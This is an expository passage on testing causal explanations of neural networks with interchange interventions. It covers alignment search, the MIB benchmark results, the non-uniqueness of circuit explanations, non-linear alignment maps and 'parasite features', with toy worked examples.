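Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained small networks with three middle layers to compare two pairs of objects. The obvious algorithm for this task checks each pair and then compares the results. In the first layer, a search over rotations found one that agreed with this algorithm on 100% of interchange interventions. The best groups of neurons found by an exhaustive search agreed on only 60%.

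A rival model whose only middle variable is the identity of the first object also solves the task perfectly, but it scored about 50% in that layer, no better than guessing. A further search for the first object's identity within the coordinates for "the first pair matches" also scored about 50%. So those coordinates seem to hold the result of the comparison, not the objects compared. The scores are the best of three runs on the same pairs the search had trained on, so scores on new pairs would be better.

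In small networks with random weights, which can't do the task, the search couldn't raise the agreement above chance. It did better once the layer was far larger than the 16-number input, because a large random layer has many more directions to try. These results support the finding for the small trained networks, but they also show that high agreement is weaker evidence when the layer is very large.

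Another experiment used BERT, a language model, adapted to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies that he is talking to someone in a car. Negation reverses the direction, so if people aren't playing instruments, they aren't playing sitars. The simpler model has one variable for whether the changed word in one sentence implies the word in the other, and one for whether there is a negation. In the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, the search matched this model on 100% of interventions, with 256 coordinates for each variable.

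But when they searched inside the coordinates for the variable "one word implies the other", they could split those coordinates almost perfectly into one part for each word, with 97% to 98% accuracy. The ninth layer apparently holds the pair of words, and later layers can still compute the relation. The original score was perfect anyway, because copying both words from another input also copies the relation between them. High accuracy shows that the chosen activations carry all the information needed for the variable's causal role, but not that the network has already computed the variable at that point.

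### A benchmark for finding variables

When researchers choose their own tasks and input pairs, their scores are hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes the tasks and pairs in advance. In one part of the benchmark, researchers get a simpler model and try to find one of its variables in a language model. For most tasks, the score is interchange intervention accuracy, computed only on pairs where the language model gets both inputs right.

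For multiple-choice questions, the simpler model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. In some pairs, the source and the base label their choices with different letters, so copying the position and copying the letter should lead to different answers. Suppose the right answer in the source is the second choice, labeled "F", and the second choice in the base is labeled "B". Copying the position should make the language model answer "B", while copying the letter should make it answer "F".

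For two-digit addition, the simpler model is the school method of carrying a 1. The base 17 + 25 carries a 1, and the source 30 + 47 doesn't. If the language model has a separate variable for the carry, copying its value from the source into the base should change the answer from 42 to 32.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues tested several methods on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. They tried distributed alignment search, selecting individual neurons, and selecting principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The multiple-choice questions are from school science tests.

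| Variable | Language model | Alignment search | Selected neurons | Selected components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer's letter | Gemma-2 | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) |
| Answer's letter | Llama-3.1 | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) |
| Answer's position | Gemma-2 | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) |
| Answer's position | Llama-3.1 | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) |
| Carried 1 | Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) |
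| Carried 1 | Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) |

They conclude that alignment search did best overall and that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons. Alignment search's lead is clearest for the answer's position. For the answer's letter, selecting neurons did slightly better in the best layer, so changing the coordinates isn't always necessary.

The evidence for the simpler model of multiple-choice questions is fairly good, but the evidence for carrying is weak. Llama-3.1 gets 96% of the additions right, so it has some way of adding, but even in the best layer only 65% of the interventions gave the answer that carrying predicts. The model might add in another way, or carry only on some inputs. It might also store the carry somewhere the search didn't cover, or in a form that no rotation can isolate. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025)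 reports that methods with nonlinear functions scored substantially higher in a later competition on the same benchmark. However, a more flexible alignment map makes a high score easier to get.

### Degrees of abstraction

Constructive abstraction fails if the two models' results differ under even one intervention among thousands. Geiger and colleagues object that this rules out simpler models that are mostly right, and propose a graded version called approximate transformation. It requires three choices: how to measure the distance between the two models' results, how likely each intervention is, and how to summarise the distances in one number. Interchange intervention accuracy, for example, counts each result as right or wrong and takes the average. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the largest distance instead of the average.

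These choices can change how accurate a model appears. Suppose a model of the toy network omits the absolute value, so that S = x1 − x2 and y = S. If we copy both units from a source, the network returns |x1 − x2| for that source, while the model returns x1 − x2. Over all 10,000 pairs, the two agree 55% of the time, with an average error of 3.3 and a maximum error of 18. But if we use only sources where x1 ≥ x2, they always agree. A graded score therefore has to be reported with the inputs and distance measure used to compute it.

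Even then, a middling score is hard to interpret. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether the simpler model is mostly right or completely misleading if 70% of interventions succeed. Earlier work looked for the largest set of inputs on which the match was perfect, but they consider that too rigid because one failure still counts as total failure.

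They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly, and then used alignment search to look for several possible intermediate variables in each of its twelve layers. Up to layer 4, they could find each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. Between those layers, no partial sum matched perfectly, although the sum of the first two numbers matched better than the other pairs. That makes sense, since the model has access to the first number when it processes the second, but not to the third.

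The total matched perfectly in every layer, but this result is almost uninformative. If the only middle variable is the answer, copying it just replaces one answer with another. Such a model can be perfectly faithful because it has no content, meaning that it doesn't describe how the network reached the answer. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also report strength, the proportion of inputs that the explanation covers with a model that does have content.

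A combined model uses different simple models for different inputs. For example, the network might start by adding the first two numbers on some inputs and the last two on others. A program assigns as many inputs as it can to each simple model while keeping accuracy at or above a chosen level, and leaves the rest to the trivial model. On a second task, working out whether short logical formulas are true, a single model could cover at most half of the 64 inputs with 100% accuracy. One combination covered 75%, and another 88%.

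This is more informative than a single score of 70%, but part of the improvement comes from how the program groups the inputs. It sorts them using the results of the same interventions it then uses for scoring, and it counts only interventions between inputs in the same group. It also returns a list of inputs, not a rule such as "when the first number is small". Until someone finds such a rule and tests it, we don't know whether the network treats the groups differently, or why it would.

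### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

All these tests require someone to propose the simpler model. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks share an algorithm, without specifying what it is. If a small network and a large one share an algorithm, an explanation of the small one might also apply to the large one.

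The method starts by making variants of each network, changing only components that don't matter for the task, so that each variant should still use the same algorithm. It then measures how similar two networks are by how easily a linear function can turn one's activations into the other's. The resulting score, called congruity, is 0 if a network's variants are always more similar to it than the other network is, and 1 if the activations can't be used to tell the variants from the other network.

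The first test of congruity used transformers built to run known algorithms. Each transformer checks whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sort the list first and two use counting, with 100 variants of each design. Networks with the same design had high congruity. Networks with different sorting designs averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting networks. The score therefore seems to reflect how similar two algorithms are, as well as whether they are the same.

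On the indirect-object task, earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, even though the Pythia models range from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Between the families it averaged 0.13. However, Pythia-160M was unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva made the variants by changing components outside the previously reported circuits. If a circuit left out something the network uses, some variants may no longer run the original algorithm.

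## Functions that pass the tests without being the network's mechanism

A simpler causal model can agree with a network on every intervention that researchers try and still be wrong about how the network works. A small addition to the toy network shows this. The original network adds h1 (how far x1 exceeds x2) to h2 (how far x2 exceeds x1). Interchange interventions ruled out a rival account in which it subtracts the smaller input from the larger, because h1 and h2 don't determine the larger input.

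Now add a third middle unit, h3 = x1 + x2, and let the output unit ignore it. The network's answers stay the same, but the middle layer now contains enough information to work out both inputs. An alignment map can compute the rival account's variables from the activations:

- larger = (h1 + h2 + h3)/2
- smaller = (h3 − h1 − h2)/2

If the map also keeps h1 − h2 as a third coordinate, it is linear and reversible. A researcher can then copy "larger" from one input to another and convert the result back into activations.

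| Run | h1 | h2 | h3 | Larger | Smaller | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (2, 5) | 0 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Source (7, 1) | 6 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Base with "larger" copied | 1 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 5 |

The rival account predicts 7 − 2 = 5, and the network returns 5. The prediction and the output agree for every base and source, because half of h3 goes into each variable and cancels out, so "larger" minus "smaller" always equals h1 + h2. Yet nothing in the network uses the larger input. That number can't be worked out without h3, and changing h3 has no effect on the output. The agreement comes from the way the map combines the activations.

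### Many explanations of one small network

Trained networks can also fit several accounts equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's own criteria pick out a single explanation of a fixed behaviour. They used networks so small that a program could check a large share of the possible explanations. Their main example has two inputs, two middle layers of three units each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of the inputs is true. (The toy network computes it too, if its inputs are only ever 0 or 1.)

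Some researchers look for a circuit first and then interpret its parts. To reproduce this approach, the program ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR without error. It then searched for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the activations of each unit in these circuits. More than one gate may fit. For example, a unit that adds two inputs of 0 or 1 can have the value 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if any value above 0.5 counts as true, and an AND gate if only values above 1.5 do. The gates also had to be consistent with one another across the circuit, but an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit still remained.

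Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for a place where the network might implement it. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to assign the algorithms' variables to groups of units that gave 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As each middle layer grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

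These counts probably overstate the disagreement. Two circuits that can each compute XOR on their own may both be active in the whole network. If one unit computes a gate and a unit in the next layer passes the result on, both units are correct locations for the variable. The AND and OR interpretations of an adding unit can also both be accurate, since the unit's activation distinguishes three cases and each gate merges two of them. But someone who tested only one of the two algorithms would have seen a perfect score, with no sign that the other would score as well.

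*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit. In underspecification, the observations are too limited to tell the explanations apart, and restricting which ones are admissible helps. In overdetermination, the network has several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour, and the remedy is to test the network further, usually with more targeted interventions.

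### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues don't insist that there must be only one explanation. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that makes this possible. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Philosophers who defend explanatory pluralism also point out that explanations can coexist because they serve different purposes or simplify in different ways. That defence doesn't fully apply to the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed.

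Joshi and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, because they think evidence usually identifies only a class of explanations that the available experiments can't tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them. A researcher can still claim whatever the explanations in the class have in common, and can look for an experiment that would rule some of them out.

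This seems right, but uniqueness still matters when the surviving explanations would lead to different actions. If two accounts of a model's refusals place the decision in different layers, a developer who wants to strengthen those refusals needs to know which layer to change. Circuits in real models can also differ in more than superficial ways. Mahale found that his circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small had few connections in common and were almost uncorrelated in function.

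Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because several explanations remained in the XOR experiments even when Méloux and colleagues considered simplicity. They also question rejecting a quite different account only because it involves one more unit.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

If an alignment map can be any reversible function, the test loses its force almost completely. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm is then an abstraction of any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

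- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate and leave at least one coordinate spare in each layer.
- The network gives the same answers as the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

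The original toy network did not satisfy the assumption about different activations, so interchange interventions could rule out the larger-and-smaller account. Adding h3 made the network satisfy that assumption.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. At each layer, the map must make the algorithm's current variables readable, preserve information about its earlier variables in the spare coordinates, and ensure that the network outputs the algorithm's answer after any permitted intervention. Different inputs have different activations, so the layer keeps all the information the map needs. Every output also has an activation that leads to it, so there is always an activation to which the map can send an altered setting.

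The map can therefore behave rather like a lookup table. Suppose the algorithm should output "Mary" after one of its variables changes. Even if the network has no such variable, the map can convert the changed coordinates into an activation that makes the network output "Mary". Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, because constructing the map requires complete knowledge of the network and the interventions.

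Their experiments with the indirect-object task, on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, show that such maps can be learned in practice. The simpler model had one middle variable, which recorded whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. They trained a reversible neural network as the alignment map. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task.

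The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. With an eight-layer map, the match was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training began. With a linear map, the match's accuracy rose roughly as the model improved and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. So the eight-layer map made the algorithm look present long before the model could have been using it.

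The theorem doesn't cover models with random weights, because they don't give the right answers. Using an input as its own source would also reveal their mistakes, because the network then repeats its original answer. The perfect scores must therefore come from pairs of different inputs. This is a good reason to report a network's ordinary accuracy next to its score under interventions.

### Restricting the map

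One response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. The theorem then no longer applies, and linear maps followed the Pythia model's progress much better. But this restriction assumes that networks store the relevant quantities along directions, and some quantities seem to have another form. For example, language models appear to represent the days of the week as a circle. The non-linear representation dilemma is that a linear map might miss a variable the network has, while a more powerful map might find one it doesn't have.

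Researchers had a similar argument earlier about probes, which can also learn a property themselves. They proposed measuring a probe's complexity, or checking how well it could memorise arbitrary labels, but never agreed on how much complexity to allow. Sutter and colleagues face the same difficulty, since they find it intuitive that the linear results for Pythia are closer to the truth but say they can't justify this formally.

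Another reply is that a map should work on inputs it wasn't trained on. The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would extend to new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set, its accuracy was low. The map apparently depended on particular names. Tests on new sentences with familiar names had not revealed this, so it matters how the test inputs differ from the training inputs.

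The theorem refutes the claim that a perfect match under some map is enough for a network to implement an algorithm. A simple map that also works for unfamiliar names could still be useful evidence. But the larger-and-smaller example shows that simplicity and generalisation together aren't enough, because its map is linear and works for every pair of inputs.

### Directions that wake up under intervention

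Linear maps can mislead in trained networks too, and one way this happens needs only three units. Let x be either 1 or −1, and suppose a layer contains:

- u = x, which no later unit reads
- v = 0 for every input
- w = x

The output is y = w + 2v. Since v is always zero, the network simply returns x by way of w.

A researcher treats the direction halfway between u and v as a variable and copies its value from the run on x = 1 into the run on x = −1. This adds 1 to both units, so u goes from −1 to 0 and v from 0 to 1. The output becomes −1 + 2 = 1, the same as for x = 1. The intervention succeeds, but w, the only unit that carries information about x to the output in an ordinary run, still has its old value.

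*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the "interpretability illusions" that Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda reported in 2024 to a combination of two directions. One distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output. The other would affect the output but is dormant, so it doesn't vary with the input. A direction between them has a component along each. Makelov and colleagues regarded the resulting explanation as unfaithful because it relies on activations that the later computation ignores.

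Wu and colleagues, who helped develop distributed alignment search, replied that this is not necessarily a fault. Suppose an earlier component marks French text by adding 1 to each of two units, and later units read only one of them. The direction for "French" includes a unit that nothing reads, but it is still the right direction. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued that the method achieves its practical aim if its results let people predict and manipulate the network.

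The reply works against the complaint about ignored activations, but less well against the three-unit example. In that example, the network never uses v to pass on x, so an account of how it ordinarily produces its answer should leave v out, even if v could be useful for controlling the output.

Grant and colleagues (2025) describe the broader problem as divergent representations, meaning directions that are inactive in the network's own computation but become active under an intervention. According to Sutter, Yao and colleagues, the 2025 paper distinguishes harmless divergence, where the unusual part of the activation has no effect, from pernicious divergence, where it activates pathways the network wouldn't normally use. In the example, changing u is harmless but changing v is pernicious.

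Unnatural activations are sometimes necessary. In the toy network, only an unnatural combination of h1 and h2 can show whether the output unit adds them or returns the larger. Such activations give good evidence about how a unit responds to any input, but poor evidence about which route the network normally takes to an answer.

### Joining two unrelated directions

This can also happen without a dormant direction. Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that an alignment can join two unrelated directions that are both active in ordinary runs. They call the result a parasite feature.

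In one example, an English language model should continue both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". Under a false account, masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A competent model has a direction that affects whether the verb is singular or plural. If we add a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, with no connection to anything later, the model behaves exactly as before. But a map can combine the new neuron with the direction for number, and copying the combined variable from "woman" to "man" then pushes the verb towards "are".

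Real models don't need the extra neuron, because they often already distinguish inputs in ways that a given task doesn't use. The theorem in *Parasite Features* gives three conditions under which an invertible linear map can make such a connection:

- **Steering:** there is a direction along which the network gives one kind of output above a threshold t and the other kind below −t.
- **Discrimination:** there is another direction along which one kind of input always lies above a threshold d and the other kind below −d.
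- **Separation:** the two directions aren't parallel, and G/S > (M + t)/2d. G is the smallest distance between any input and a steering threshold, S is the widest spread within one kind of input along the discriminating direction, and M is the size of the largest value along the steering direction.

The map measures the difference between source and base along the discriminating direction, multiplies it by a fixed scale, and adds the result along the steering direction. The scale must be large enough to push every input across the threshold when source and base are of different kinds, but small enough that variation within one kind doesn't push any input across. The separation condition ensures that such a scale exists.

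Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, masculine subjects have gender values between −1.1 and −0.9, and feminine subjects have values between 0.9 and 1.1. All the subjects are singular, with a number value of −2, and the network favours a singular verb when the number value is below −1 and a plural verb when it is above 1. With d = 0.8, the condition is met, since 1/0.2 = 5 and (2 + 1)/1.6 is about 1.9. The map can use a multiplier of 2. Copying from a feminine to a masculine subject then raises the number value by at least 3.6, to 1.6 or more, so the verb becomes plural. Copying between two masculine subjects changes the number value by at most 0.4, so the verb stays singular.

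A rotation has less freedom because it reads and writes along the same direction. If the two original directions are perpendicular, the rotation can pass on at most half of the difference, which in this example would raise the number value only to about −1. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

The theorem seems to need a condition that it doesn't list. When an input is its own source, the intervention changes nothing, so the network must already give the algorithm's answer. The gender example doesn't meet this condition because "woman" keeps its singular verb, so a perfect match is impossible. The intervention can still push the output strongly in the predicted direction, which is what the gender experiment measured.

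### From gender to carrying a 1

In Pythia-1B, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found maps that strongly shifted the verb according to the subject's gender. Each map was a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. No researcher would believe the resulting account of grammar, so this parasite feature does little harm. A false variable that researchers would expect to find is more worrying.

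Whether a sum carries a 1 is such a variable. Copying its value from one sum to another should change the answer by 10 if only one of them carries, but rotations hadn't achieved this reliably in Llama-3.1. The slightly more flexible map succeeded, most clearly in layer 20. This seems to suggest that the model had represented the carry all along and that rotations were too weak to find it.

To check this, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved the model's activations to many points on the plane formed by the two coordinates. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while moving along the other diagonal added 10 to the answer or subtracted 10 from it. The carry variable appeared to be two perpendicular directions that the map had joined. In a comparable test of subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects also changed the verb.

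Removing the whole plane from the activations lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly seems to need the plane to add. Removing random planes gave an average accuracy of 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13 points, so the loss is slightly larger than random removal would usually cause.

As they acknowledge, other components might have compensated for the missing plane, so the small loss doesn't prove that the plane is unused. Another of their experiments is harder to explain by such compensation. They used the difference between sums with and without a carry to change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, and succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for each. A real carry should change the tens digit, but there is no reason for it to add 3. If the same method can connect the carry to any of these changes, its success with 10 is weak evidence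 that the model makes that connection itself.

Even so, the result doesn't rule out a carry variable elsewhere in the model or in a non-linear form. It is also somewhat unclear when two directions count as unrelated, because Sutter, Yao and colleagues define this only informally. They suggest it is enough if the directions concern unrelated features of the training data, or if moving along one doesn't affect how the other changes the output. A subject's gender and a verb's number clearly meet the first condition. Arithmetic relates a carry to the tens digit, so that pair fails the first condition, and whether the two directions count as unrelated depends on the evidence from inside the network.

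### What further checks can catch

Researchers have proposed several conditions that an account should meet in addition to predicting interventions. Each is useful against some failures and misses others:

| Further condition | Failure it can catch | What may still pass |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on the alignment map | A map that works out the algorithm's answer itself | A false account with a linear map, such as the larger-and-smaller one |
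| Natural activations | Effects that depend on dormant directions | A map that moves one input's activations to where another input's would be |
| Comparison with random networks | A method that finds the algorithm wherever it looks | A false account that depends on directions created by training |
| Generalisation to new inputs | A map that has memorised its training cases | Parasite features that hold for whole categories of input |
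| A necessity test | Variables that control the output but play no part in producing it | A false variable that overlaps with the real mechanism |

It helps to set limits on the map before the experiment, so that a researcher can't keep adding flexibility until the score is high. It also helps to report how the score changes as the map becomes more flexible. By itself, a jump in the score after a small increase in flexibility, as with the carry, doesn't show whether the more flexible map found a variable the rotation missed or created one.

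Requiring natural activations would rule out the linear map in the larger-and-smaller example, since it left h1 at 1 and h2 at 4, and no input makes both positive. But a non-linear map could also keep track of which input was larger. After copying "larger" from (7, 1) into (2, 5), it could produce 0, 5 and 9, which are the activations for (2, 7). Parasite features can meet this requirement in the same way. As Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out, the altered activation may be one that the model often produces, but not for that input.

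The comparison with random networks has a precedent in neuroscience. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, some brain regions appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis didn't correct for the large number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running every analysis on a network that can't contain the proposed mechanism. A network with random weights is the simplest choice. Researchers can also randomise only one part of a trained network or use a copy from early in training, which helps show where and when an effect appears.

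Comparison with an untrained network would have ruled out the eight-layer maps for Pythia, which scored just as well before training. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this test a low bar. A random network might have no direction that reliably adds 10 to an answer, so a parasite feature that uses such a direction could easily score better in the trained network and pass.

Testing a map on new inputs is a good way to detect memorisation, but not parasite features. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues had Llama-3.1 classify the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". They trained a map to make the classification depend on whether the subject was entertainment or food, and tested it on nouns and adjectives that weren't in its training data. Copying between the two categories still raised the probability of the intended answer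 relative to the other by a factor of about 37. The map generalised because the model does distinguish food from entertainment, although it doesn't normally use that distinction to classify sentiment.

Necessity tests address this more directly, because they check whether the network needs the proposed variable when it does the task normally. Compensation can make a useful part look unnecessary, as with the backup name movers. A test can also make an unnecessary variable look necessary. If a researcher replaced the toy network's "larger" coordinate with its average, the output would usually be wrong, because that coordinate contains half of h1 and half of h2. The researcher might conclude that the network needs the value of the larger input. Replacing h3 alone would show otherwise, because the account requires h3 but the network works without it.
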